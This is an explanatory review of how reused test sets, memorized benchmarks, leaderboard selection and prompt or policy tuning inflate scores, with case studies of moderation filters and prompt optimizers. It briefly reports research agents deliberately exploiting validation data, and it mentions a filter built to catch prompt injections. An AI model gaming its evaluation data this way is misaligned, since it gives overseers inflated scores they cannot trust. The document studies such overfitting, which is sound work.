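Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and another had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people. The other three had very small test sets, one with 90 public examples and the others with 209 and 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues don't attribute these gaps to adaptive overfitting, partly because the gaps shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

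Individual contestants can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which the public leader had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, then finished eighth. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Kaggle contestant describes a model that scored 0.856 in public and 0.832 in private. The contestant's own best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored 0.844 in public, so choosing by public score would have discarded it.

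### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. All 66 models got the same 27.8% of the images right and the same 4.7% wrong.

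When models agree this much, testing another one adds little risk of a high score by chance. With 50,000 test images, a standard calculation shows that researchers can test about 257,000 models before the chance that any score is off by more than 1 point reaches 5%. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that limit to about four times as many. Both figures assume that nobody used test results to choose the models. But Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from an automated search that used earlier scores to decide what to try next.

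Another explanation is that successful strategies are short. Bertran and colleagues tested this with the same research agents they used for the one-bit Ladder. After an agent had tuned a model, another agent summarized its strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh agent then built a model from the summary and the training data, without seeing any validation scores, and the new model largely matched the original's performance. A 32-token summary can hold very little information about the validation set, so the strategy can't have depended much on individual validation examples. When the first agent had deliberately exploited the validation data, its extra gains disappeared in the rebuilt model.

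The number of classes may matter too. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt show that an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the labels finds it harder to overfit when there are more classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a policy that only flags or allows messages has two.

### Language models and less reassuring results

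Scores for language models have been less reliable. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a fresh copy of the popular math test GSM8k, with 1,205 problems written by people without help from a language model. To check that the new problems weren't harder, the researchers had other people solve as many as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.36 new problems, compared with 4.07 old ones. People trying to pick out one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

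Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But this correlation was modest (0.36), and one of the most overfit models assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers also trained on similar problems or used GSM8k scores to decide which version of a model to release.

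Memorization is a different problem from the one Recht and colleagues were looking for. The classifiers they tested were trained on images separate from the test set, but language models learn from huge collections of text that may contain the test itself. A written safety policy can also have this problem if its author copies test cases into it.

Memorization can even change how models rank. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their reference solutions. Across 20 benchmarks, it had the highest average of four models, at 85.2%. Counting every recited item as wrong lowered its average to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having memorized them.

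The same researchers also tested two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. One agent's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the other's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Overfitting is a likely cause, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a lower score on new tasks can also mean those tasks are harder.

Picking the best of many scores can mislead even when the test questions are always new. Chatbot Arena is a website where people submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site.

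To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Meta's versions weren't identical, so some of the gain from choosing among them may have been real.

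### Whether the reassuring results apply to safety policies

The image benchmarks and Kaggle contests differ from the homework example in several ways that affect overfitting.

| | ImageNet | Four most popular Kaggle accuracy contests | Homework policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 50,000 | 3,171 to 530,455 (public part) | 200 |
| Versions tried | About ten years of models | 5,859 to 35,247 submissions | Up to 50 |
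| Can developers read individual errors? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can developers edit the test set? | No | No | Yes |

The policy team tries far fewer versions, but test-set size matters much more. The Kaggle contest with 35,247 submissions had about 249,000 public examples. If every submission had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best public score would be only about 0.3 points too high. For the best of 50 policy edits on 200 prompts, the same calculation gave 6 points. The contest shows that ordinary contestants don't behave like the voting attacker, who might have gained tens of points. But it is weak evidence about a test set with 200 examples, and Roelofs and colleagues set aside the contests of about that size as outliers.

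Similarity between versions should help the policy team. It reduced the inflation from 6 points to 2.5 in the earlier calculation, but that calculation assumed that the differing verdicts flipped at random. If the team instead reads an error and writes a sentence to fix it, the team already knows that the changed verdicts will raise the score.

A policy sentence that fixes only one prompt adds half a point on a set of 200 prompts, so ten such sentences would add 5 points, as much as all the adaptive overfitting in the homework example. On ImageNet, gaining 5 points would require fixing 2,500 images. Researchers could look at ImageNet errors too, but they usually responded by changing a model's design or training, which affects many images at once. A policy with ten narrow exemptions is also unlike the short strategies that survived compression in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues.

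In the first experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), on identifying passages in recordings of the Quran, coding agents received a failure report that listed the expected answers, so the researchers couldn't tell from the score whether an agent had found a better method or memorized the test. For the next experiment, the researchers removed the answers from the report and set aside 107 of the 258 recordings for a final test that the agents never saw.

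None of the reassuring studies covers a team that edits its own test set. ImageNet researchers all used the same images, and Kaggle contestants couldn't change the labels. The homework team gained 3 points by relabeling six messages, and it also replaced messages it found confusing. Such choices can change scores substantially. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between two sets of correctly labeled pictures that Recht and colleagues drew from the same pool. A team that keeps removing unclear prompts may therefore see a large gain even if the rule stays the same.

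The reassuring results also concern rankings more than scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems makes this distinction on its page about *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2025 book by Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote the Ladder paper. The page describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy figures generally don't carry over between datasets.

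On the fresh copy of ImageNet, the ranking of models held even though the best model lost more than 10 points. A stable ranking helps a team choose between two drafts of a policy if their scores differ by more than chance would explain. On 200 prompts, a 2-point lead is only four prompts. To decide whether the chosen draft is safe enough to release, the team needs an accurate score, because the decision depends on how many violations the draft will miss.

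## Written moderation policies revised against their own test cases

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) introduced the practice that the homework team followed, in which people revise a written policy by looking at where a language model's labels differ from their own. Policy experts write a policy and label a small number of examples. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the two disagree, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for an ambiguity in the policy and clarify it. They repeat this until they are "satisfied with the policy quality". According to OpenAI, the method cut policy development from months to hours.

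This is a sensible way to find unclear wording, because a disagreement often means the text can be read two ways. But OpenAI's description includes no held-out set. The examples that prompt a clarification are also used to test it, so agreement on them will tend to rise even if the guideline is no clearer for other content.

### PolicyGuard, from first draft to frozen policy

PolicyGuard follows the same loop but ends with a sealed test. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI built it to check prompts that developers send to coding assistants. It blocks prompts that contain passwords, personal data or confidential business information, as well as prompt injections, which are texts meant to manipulate a model. The filter is an existing model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that reads a policy file along with each prompt. The team improves the filter only by editing that file, whose final version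 has 106 lines.

The tests in *PolicyGuard* use 2,000 synthetic prompts, of which the filter should block 982 and allow 1,018. Two people labeled the prompts, with a procedure for settling disagreements. Many prompts came from templates in which only names or values change, so the team divided the prompts into four sets and kept each template family within one set. Otherwise, a test prompt containing a leaked password might differ from a tuning prompt only in the server name.

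| Set | Prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 421 | Writing the first draft |
| Validation | 435 | Finding errors and checking edits |
| Hidden holdout | 217 | Sealed evaluation |
| Frozen test | 927 | Sealed evaluation |

After writing a draft from the development set, the team ran it on the validation set, sorted the errors into types and wrote an edit for each type. It then reran the validation set to check that the edits had helped without breaking anything else. This took about 15 minutes of human work over three sessions and added about ten lines. Two were instructions to block text with Korean markers of confidentiality, and two covered test credentials that look like real ones. Three stated that a phrase such as "for testing purposes" doesn't exempt a prompt. The rest were three new examples.

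The team then stopped revising the policy, following its rule to stop after two rounds with less than 1% improvement. It froze the policy, recorded a digital fingerprint of the file and ran both sealed sets in one session.

The filter classified all 217 holdout prompts correctly. On the frozen test it was right 96.8% of the time, catching 355 of 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and blocking 17 of 559 harmless ones (3.0%). *PolicyGuard* charts the validation scores from the editing stages without listing the values, but the final score can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 3.2 points above the accuracy on the frozen test. That leaves little room for adaptive overfitting, unless the frozen test prompts happened to be easier than the validation prompts.

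The holdout may well have been easier than the frozen test. If the filter's true accuracy were 96.8% on both sealed sets, the chance of getting all 217 holdout prompts right would be less than one in a thousand, assuming the prompts were independent. Alternatively, the filter may tend to get all the prompts in a template family right or all of them wrong, in which case the 217 prompts amount to far fewer independent tests. The frozen test is a better guide than the perfect holdout score, which *PolicyGuard* calls strong evidence against overfitting.

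Fifteen minutes of editing also gives a policy little opportunity to overfit, less than software that repeatedly rewrites prompts without a human author. The comparisons on the frozen test left out the first draft, so they can't show how much of the gain from editing carried over. They did include a one-line instruction, with which the same model caught only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts. Most of the benefit of a detailed policy therefore held up on new prompts, but the first draft may already have provided much of it.

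Format also affected accuracy, which fell to 90.7% when the team rewrote the final policy as JSON, a structured data format, without changing its content. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, had already described this kind of labeling as "quite brittle". They advised putting common or important categories first, because the order of the sections can change which category a model assigns to borderline content.

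The edits may also work best with the model whose errors prompted them. Using the same frozen file, three other models detected 89.7% (Ministral 8B), 86.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 64.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the sensitive prompts. These models may instead be worse at the task, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A team that changes the model that applies its policy needs to test the policy again.

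### What PolicyGuard's sealed prompts share with its tuning prompts

All four sets come from the same synthetic dataset and were labeled by the same process. About 34% of the prompts are in Korean, 60% are in English, and the rest are in Japanese or Chinese. The rule on Korean markers was the most useful edit, and it could also help on the sealed sets because they come from the same dataset. It would do almost nothing at a company whose developers write in German or Spanish.

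The errors on the frozen test suggest that some edits had side effects. Of the 17 harmless prompts that the filter blocked, three contained Korean words that sound like confidentiality markers and five contained clearly labeled test data. In both areas, an edit had told the filter to block more. Another seven only discussed procedures, such as how to replace an API key.

The filter is designed to block a prompt whenever the model's answer isn't in the required format. In the frozen test, 93 of the 927 answers were in the wrong format, but the team used a fallback step to recover the decisions instead of blocking those prompts automatically. If a company followed the design, and the misformatted answers were spread evenly across prompts, the false-positive rate would be about 13%, not 3%.

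Companies don't release their logs because of the same privacy concerns that make the filter useful, so the team had no real prompts to test on. PolicyGuard's sealed sets can therefore reveal adaptive overfitting but not distribution shift.

### Writing test cases to find out what a rule should say

A sealed test set is useful only if someone knows the right labels, and the person writing a new rule may not know them yet. Lee and Kahng develop the test set and the prompt together, mainly so that testing can keep up with fast prompt editing, but they also say that labeling and explaining failures can help policy writers clarify their policy. They cite earlier research on "criteria drift", in which people's standards change as they look at a model's output. Labels written at the start may therefore not match what the policy writer wants by the end.

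The tool generates messages that the current prompt is likely to handle badly. When the user marks a verdict as wrong, the tool requests a reason and generates three similar messages to check whether the reason applies to them too. It then suggests a change to the prompt and runs the new version on every case collected so far.

In the user study, 16 people each wrote two moderation prompts, one for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews, with up to ten minutes for each. They used the full tool for one task and a version without generated cases or suggestions for the other. With the full tool, they collected about 14 test cases on average, compared with 8, and marked 52% of the cases as failures at some point, compared with 27%. Twelve participants agreed or strongly agreed that the full tool clarified their policy decisions, and six said the same of the reduced version.

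To measure performance on unseen cases, Lee and Kahng had each participant label 20 real posts after each task, then compared these labels with the verdicts of the participant's final prompt. The average F1 score was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the reduced version, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024).

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rule, and recall is the share of violations that the system flags. The formula is

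F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a set contains 100 violations and a guard flags 120 messages, 80 of them correctly. The guard's precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73. A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall, but harmless messages that the guard correctly leaves unflagged don't affect it.

The benefit of growing a test set therefore extended to real posts. But the labels came from the person who had just written the prompt, so F1 measures whether the prompt does what its author now wants. A moderator or a forum member might label the same posts differently. The study also compares two tools and doesn't compare each participant's tuning score with the score on real posts, so it doesn't show how much the tuning scores overstated performance. They might have understated it, since the tool is designed to find hard cases.

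A simulation in the same paper gives more direct evidence about which revisions also help on new posts. Lee and Kahng replaced the human author with four sets of fixed rules, each representing a different view of what to moderate, and tested the prompts on the same real posts. Accuracy rose from 40% to 43% when the tool revised the prompt without a reason or similar cases, and to 50% when it had both. A sentence written to fix one error therefore helped much less on new posts than one checked against several related cases.

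Accuracy in the simulation rose from 41% to a peak of 59% in the seventh of eight rounds, with more than half of the gain in the first round. It fell by 0.3 points in the last round, too small a drop to show clearly that further tuning did harm. Even the peak accuracy is poor for a yes-or-no decision.

### Changing the policy, the dataset and the model together

Lee and Kahng's tool leaves the underlying model alone. SafeVision, a guard model for images described by Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, comes from a loop that changes the policy, the training data and the model in every round:

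1. The researchers train the model on labeled images and run it on a validation set.
2. GPT-4o examines the errors. If they involve a kind of content that the policy doesn't define, GPT-4o updates the policy.
3. Four models, including the one in training, vote on whether each image fits its category under the new policy. Images with a low total drop out of the dataset.
4. The researchers retrain the model on the remaining images and start again, until the dataset stops shrinking or performance stops improving.

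The trained model gains influence over the dataset with each round. In round t its vote has a weight of w√t, and the other three models share the rest equally. If w were 0.25, the trained model would have a quarter of the vote in the first round and half in the fourth. Xu and colleagues increase its weight because its accuracy improves over time, which makes sense for cleaning up noisy labels. But the images it votes out are likely to be ones it would get wrong. If a team also filtered its test images this way, the score could rise without the model improving.

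Policy updates seemed to help. In an experiment on part of the data, accuracy after three rounds was 80.1% when the researchers updated both the policy and the model, 75.2% when they updated only the model, and 56.0% when they updated only the policy. After the loop, they trained the model on corrected answers to its validation errors, so the validation set became training data too.

Xu and colleagues kept the 2,454 images for the final test separate from the training and validation images, but screening before the split still affected the test. Four models had screened the whole collection, and only images that all four assigned to the proposed category remained. One of the four was InternVL2.5-8B, which the researchers then trained to become SafeVision-8B. The test set therefore excluded images that InternVL2.5-8B had failed to recognize before that training.

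Adding a category to the policy or changing a definition may also change the correct labels for some test images. If the old labels stay in place, the model is tested on an outdated policy, but correcting them changes the test. A fair test requires people to label new images under the final policy, without seeing the model's verdicts.

Results on other datasets give some idea of how much this matters. GPT-4o serves as a rough guide to how hard each set is:

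| Test images | SafeVision-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVision's own test set | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| VisionHarm-C, collected by the same team | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| LLaVAGuard | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| UnsafeBench | 71.4% | 70.3% |

Both models do worse on the two datasets from other teams, so some of SafeVision's drop probably reflects harder images or different definitions. SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o is larger on LLaVAGuard than on its own test set, but nearly disappears on UnsafeBench. The false-positive rates differ more. SafeVision flagged 2.0% of the harmless images in its own test set and 16.3% of those in UnsafeBench, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 10.6% to 6.9%. A platform that relied on SafeVision's own test would underestimate how often the model flags harmless images like those in UnsafeBench.

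### Drafting rules from the web

Deep Policy Research, the system in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, largely avoids adaptive overfitting because it gets its rules from web pages, not from errors on test cases. It starts with a one-sentence definition of a category such as harassment. A language model writes search queries, extracts rules from the results, removes or merges weak and redundant ones, and sorts the rest into sections. It then looks for gaps and searches again, for three rounds in total.

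The researchers tested the resulting policies on the moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, which covers five kinds of harmful content. They set aside only five examples of each kind for validation and used the rest for testing. A small "reader" model applied each policy. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, average F1 rose from 0.752 for the one-sentence definition to 0.792 for the full policy. With Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.810 to 0.831.

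Five examples contain little to overfit to, so these gains are more credible than gains of the same size on a heavily used tuning set. The gains are uneven. With Qwen, about three-quarters of the average gain came from harassment, where F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.752. F1 fell slightly in two of the ten comparisons.

A prompt with three unsafe and three safe examples did worse than the one-sentence definition for both readers, averaging 0.707 for one and 0.741 for the other. The researchers chose these examples at random, whereas PolicyGuard's team picked examples to illustrate particular rules. Still, the result suggests that adding examples to a policy without choosing them carefully can make it less effective.

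Rules generated from web sources can't cover what only the company knows. In a second experiment, the researchers took an expert-written ad policy from Taboola, an advertising company, and replaced single sections with generated ones. The generated section on exploitative ads was almost as good as the original, with an F1 of 0.908 compared with 0.920. The one on misleading financial claims reached only 0.597, compared with 0.833. The experts' version of that section relied on internal compliance language that the system couldn't find online. A team has to get such rules from its own experts and cases, even though tuning on those cases risks overfitting.

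### How well gpt-oss-safeguard follows a policy

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, the model behind PolicyGuard, to apply whatever policy it receives at run time. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares it with the gpt-oss models it is based on and with gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model. The first column below shows accuracy on an internal test, and the other two show F1 as a percentage.

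| Model | Internal test | OpenAI's 2022 dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The internal scores look low because the model applies several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy.

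The extra training raised the internal score by 12 to 14 points but F1 on the other two sets by only 3 to 4 points. Much of that difference comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. If we again assume five policies, the larger model's accuracy on each would have risen from about 80% to 86%.

Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard score higher than gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's two datasets but slightly lower on ToxicChat, a public benchmark built from people's questions to an open-source chatbot. This could mean that the models learned OpenAI's own policies better than they learned to follow policies in general. However, the gap on ToxicChat is under 2 points, and the models worked there from a short handwritten prompt, not a full policy.

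*BELLS-O* (2026), an outside comparison of guard models, found that the smaller version caught between 71% and 99% of harmful exchanges, depending on the type of harm, with 100 exchanges for each type. These figures don't measure how often it flagged harmless exchanges, and a guard model can raise its catch rate by flagging more of everything.

Random posts from a real platform are a harder test. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used posts from the social network Bluesky, which the researchers had labeled by hand, to test other models that read a written policy. Only 27 of 1,000 random posts broke the rules. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught about two-thirds of them and had an F1 of 0.60. It wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the harmless posts, but these made up 45% of its flags.

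On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the same model had an F1 of 0.92. The researchers judged 84% of these posts to be real violations, so a guard that flagged every post would have scored 0.91. An F1 above 0.9 on a tuning set made up mostly of violations may therefore be little evidence that a guard can tell violations from acceptable posts.

Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to short label descriptions raised F1 on the random posts by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts flagged. Most of these rules came from the documentation of a moderation service that Bluesky uses, so the improvement didn't depend on tuning the text to the test posts. With only 27 violations, though, catching one more raises recall by almost 4 points.

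## Automatic prompt optimization and how much of its gain survives

A prompt optimizer is software that tunes a prompt automatically. One language model, the solver, answers a set of tuning examples using the current prompt. Another model, the optimizer, reads the failures and writes a new prompt. The software scores each version and, after some rounds, usually keeps the one that scored best.

Researchers often also score the original and final prompts on held-out examples, so these experiments are the closest measurements of what happens when software edits a written policy. Most of the tasks have little to do with safety. They include arithmetic, legal questions and citing sources, where people agree on the right answer more often than in content moderation.

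### Gains and losses, answer by answer

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) tracked which individual answers changed when an optimizer rewrote a prompt. GPT-5 wrote the revisions for two smaller solver models in up to three rounds. The researchers gave it every failure in one set of examples and, from the second round, the answers in a validation set that its last revision had fixed or broken. They used a separate test set only to score the original and final prompts.

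One task was to decide whether a courtroom statement is hearsay under US evidence law. The task resembles moderation in form, in that the solver applies a written rule and answers yes or no. GPT-5 turned the original one-sentence instruction into a six-step procedure. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the solver, accuracy on the 25 validation examples rose from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test examples, the number of correct answers rose from 35 to 36, because the new prompt corrected seven answers but introduced six new errors. With GPT-4o-mini, validation accuracy rose 12 points and test accuracy fell 2.

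Other tasks went better. Across all 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples, so about two-thirds of the gain survived. Twelve prompts improved on validation, but three of those each got one fewer test answer right. That is weak evidence of harm, since rerunning an unchanged prompt could also change the count by one.

In the privacy task, which was the closest to safety, the prompt told the solver how to remove personal details from a request before sending it to an outside model. The two solvers gained 13.3 and 23.3 points on validation, and 10.5 and 26.3 points on test. The test gains come from only 38 requests, and the leak measure counts only exact matches, so it misses paraphrased details.

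Mitra and Mahmud also tested the effect of giving the optimizer the test questions. In a separate hearsay run, accuracy on 64 test questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimizer had not seen them, but reached 95.3% when it received them as feedback. A policy team that reads its errors and then reports the score on the same prompts is in a similar position.

### A prompt that did much worse after editing

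The largest loss comes from *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), which re-implemented GEPA, an optimizer that has a model diagnose failures and keeps several promising prompts as candidates. The re-implementation tuned prompts on 30 arithmetic word problems and tested them on 50 others. Over five runs, its prompts averaged 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the unedited prompt. Singh's own extended optimizer reached 46.4%, still below the unedited prompt. A fixed prompt written for math problems scored 70.0%.

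Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, but the training scores don't fit that explanation well. Overfitting usually produces a large gain on the tuning data, but in the one run with published training scores, GEPA's accuracy on the 30 tuning problems rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%, or two more correct answers. The unedited prompt scored about 33% on the tuning problems and 62.4% on the test problems, so the tuning problems were probably much harder, or the scoring differed. Singh notes that some training scores recorded for other versions of the optimizer are impossible with 30 problems.

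The loss didn't recur elsewhere. On a set of logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the unedited prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B as the solver, they scored 71.1% on the arithmetic task, compared with about 70% for the unedited prompt. Still, the earlier loss shows that an optimizer can return a much worse prompt than it started with, so a team should always include the original prompt in the final test.

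### Testing on topics the optimizer never saw

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Because several questions could come from the same article, they put all questions from an article into the same set, so that an answer copied into the prompt couldn't help on the test. The training and validation sets had 24 tasks each, and the test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics. Language models judged whether the answer was right and whether the cited pages supported the claims.

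On a 100-point scale, the score rose by 20.2 points on validation and 7.9 on the test. One repeat run gained 29.0 points on validation and 13.0 on the test, and another gained 14.7 and 11.2. On average, half of the validation gain survived on the test. All three test gains were far larger than chance would explain, but reporting only the first run's validation score would have overstated its gain by a factor of about 2.6.

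Memorization does not seem to be the cause, even though the optimizer had written answers to training questions into the prompt and they filled nearly half of it. On those same questions, the prompt gained only 9.0 points, about the same as on new topics, so the copied answers did not make the agent better.

Lumer and colleagues instead blame the use of 24 tasks and a noisy judge to choose a winner. A rough calculation supports them. The change in score on a single task had a standard deviation of about 32 points, so the average over 24 tasks had a standard error of about 6.5. Choosing the best of six revisions could raise the winning score by as much as about 8 points through luck, which is two-thirds of the 12.3-point gap in the first run.

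The researchers also removed the memorized answers from the winning prompt, leaving general rules such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 test tasks, this version kept 4.7 points of the full prompt's 8.3-point gain, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Much of the gain that carried over to new topics therefore came from advice a person could have written.

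### A clinical-records study with almost no gap

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, found that an optimized prompt lost none of its gain on a holdout used only once. Three differently worded prompts asked a model to extract the same facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether a patient had kidney injury. One prompt often disagreed with the other two, so an optimizer rewrote it using 150 summaries. After two rounds, the targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75. Murin then locked the prompts and ran them on the holdout, which was 150 new summaries.

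The median agreement between prompts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 on both sets (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This result is reassuring about the procedure, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because three prompts can agree on a wrong answer. The optimizer also had few chances to overfit, and a median over many fields and pairs of prompts may hardly change when one prompt does.

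*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) tests accuracy more directly. GEPA's prompts mostly improved a model's detection of errors in test notes from the same source as the tuning notes. The researchers suggest that one unexpected result may reflect overfitting to the validation data.

### TextReg and the buildup of narrow rules

A prompt can pass a held-out test and still fail when the task changes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven. They found that optimizers tend to add narrow instructions that fix particular examples. In a counting task, for instance, an optimizer might add a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables instead of a broader rule to list every item before counting.

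Fu and colleagues describe the problem with a formula:

inefficiency = prompt length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

Scope is the degree to which a rule is relevant across the inputs of interest. If a 350-token prompt has rules with an average scope of 0.4, its inefficiency is 210. A 160-token prompt with an average scope of 0.7 scores 48. In machine learning, regularization means penalizing complexity during training so that a model fits fewer accidental details. TextReg applies this idea to prompts in three steps:

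1. A language model sorts each proposed correction into general rules, patches for single cases and changes of style. It keeps only the general rules, and gives more weight to corrections that have come up before.
2. After each rewrite, the system compares the new prompt with the old one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, the system asks for a shorter version. If a language model judges that the rules have become narrower, it asks for broader ones.
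3. The optimizer rewrites the prompt with both kinds of feedback. Fixing the task has priority, and the requests for brevity and breadth affect only how it words the fix.

The system relies on a language model's judgment of whether a rule's scope has shrunk. It never calculates the inefficiency score, because nobody can measure scope directly.

The researchers compared TextReg with TextGrad, an established optimizer without these controls. Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, while their accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens, with 47.0% accuracy. But TextGrad did slightly better on new three-object puzzles, scoring 92.2% to TextReg's 91.5% on one type and 89.8% to 86.0% on the other. A sealed set of three-object puzzles would therefore have favored TextGrad's prompts, even though they did worse on the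 harder seven-object puzzles.

Some of TextReg's advantage comes from extra computation, because it makes about twice as many calls to the optimizing model as TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad choose among eight rewrites at each step, so that both methods made a similar number of calls, TextReg's average lead on the five- and seven-object puzzles shrank from 7.0 points to 2.3.

Discarding one-off corrections could also be risky in a safety policy, because a rule about a rare but severe harm might look like a patch for a single case. A team that uses this kind of regularization would need to protect such rules from deletion.

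### What a generalization bound adds

A generalization bound is a guaranteed ceiling on the error rate for new examples from the same source, calculated from the tuning data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, computed bounds for prompts that ask a model whether an online comment is hate speech. Their bound depends on the error rate on the tuning examples (e), the number of examples (n) and how surprising the prompt's wording is (K). K is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the prompt after reading a short description of the task. With 90% confidence,

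error ≤ e + √(2ec) + 2c, where c = (K + ln(20√n)) / n.

Optimizing for a low bound on error produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?" It had a tuning error of 13.1% on 160 examples and a K of 17.4, so c is 0.143 and the bound is 13.1 + 19.4 + 28.7, or about 61%. Optimizing only for accuracy produced a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. The tuning error fell to 8.7%, but K rose to 83.3. With 160 examples, the bound would be about 151%, which guarantees nothing. The short prompt had a lower error on test data, 11.2% compared with 14.1% for the long one.

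Madras and colleagues report lower ceilings of 46.8% for the short prompt and 95.3% for the long one at 160 examples. Their figures match the formula only if the last term is c instead of 2c, so they are probably too low. The short prompt has the lower ceiling with either term.

The bound holds for all possible prompts at once, so it remains valid however many versions the optimizer tried. It gets looser as the wording gets longer or more unusual, which is a mathematical reason to prefer short prompts, but it is too loose for judging a full policy. If a 1,000-token policy had a K of 2,000, a team would need about 80,000 examples just to bring the last term down to 5 points. A few hundred sealed examples would give a much more precise estimate.

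### Conditions that separate small losses from large ones

A prompt's gains on a small tuning set may not carry over to new data. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes attempts to improve prompts for automated judges that check AI-written clinical notes. Gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 held-out ones. One prompt that the researchers had accepted on the smaller set raised false alarms 21.9% of the time on new data. They later saved a new prompt only if it beat the old one on held-out data, and none did.

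*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) optimized the prompts for a panel of three AI judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim. Two revised panels each got 16 of 24 development examples right, compared with 15 for the original. On 120 held-out examples, one scored 5.8 points above the original and the other 2.5 points below it. Rerunning the original moved its score by about 3.3 points.

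| Study | Examples behind tuning score | Tuning gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Mahmud, 17 prompts | 14 to 32 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 30 to 66 |
| Lumer and colleagues, average of 3 runs | 24 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 500 |
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | 20 | 5 to 7 | None found | 47 |
| Ji, better panel | 24 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 120 |
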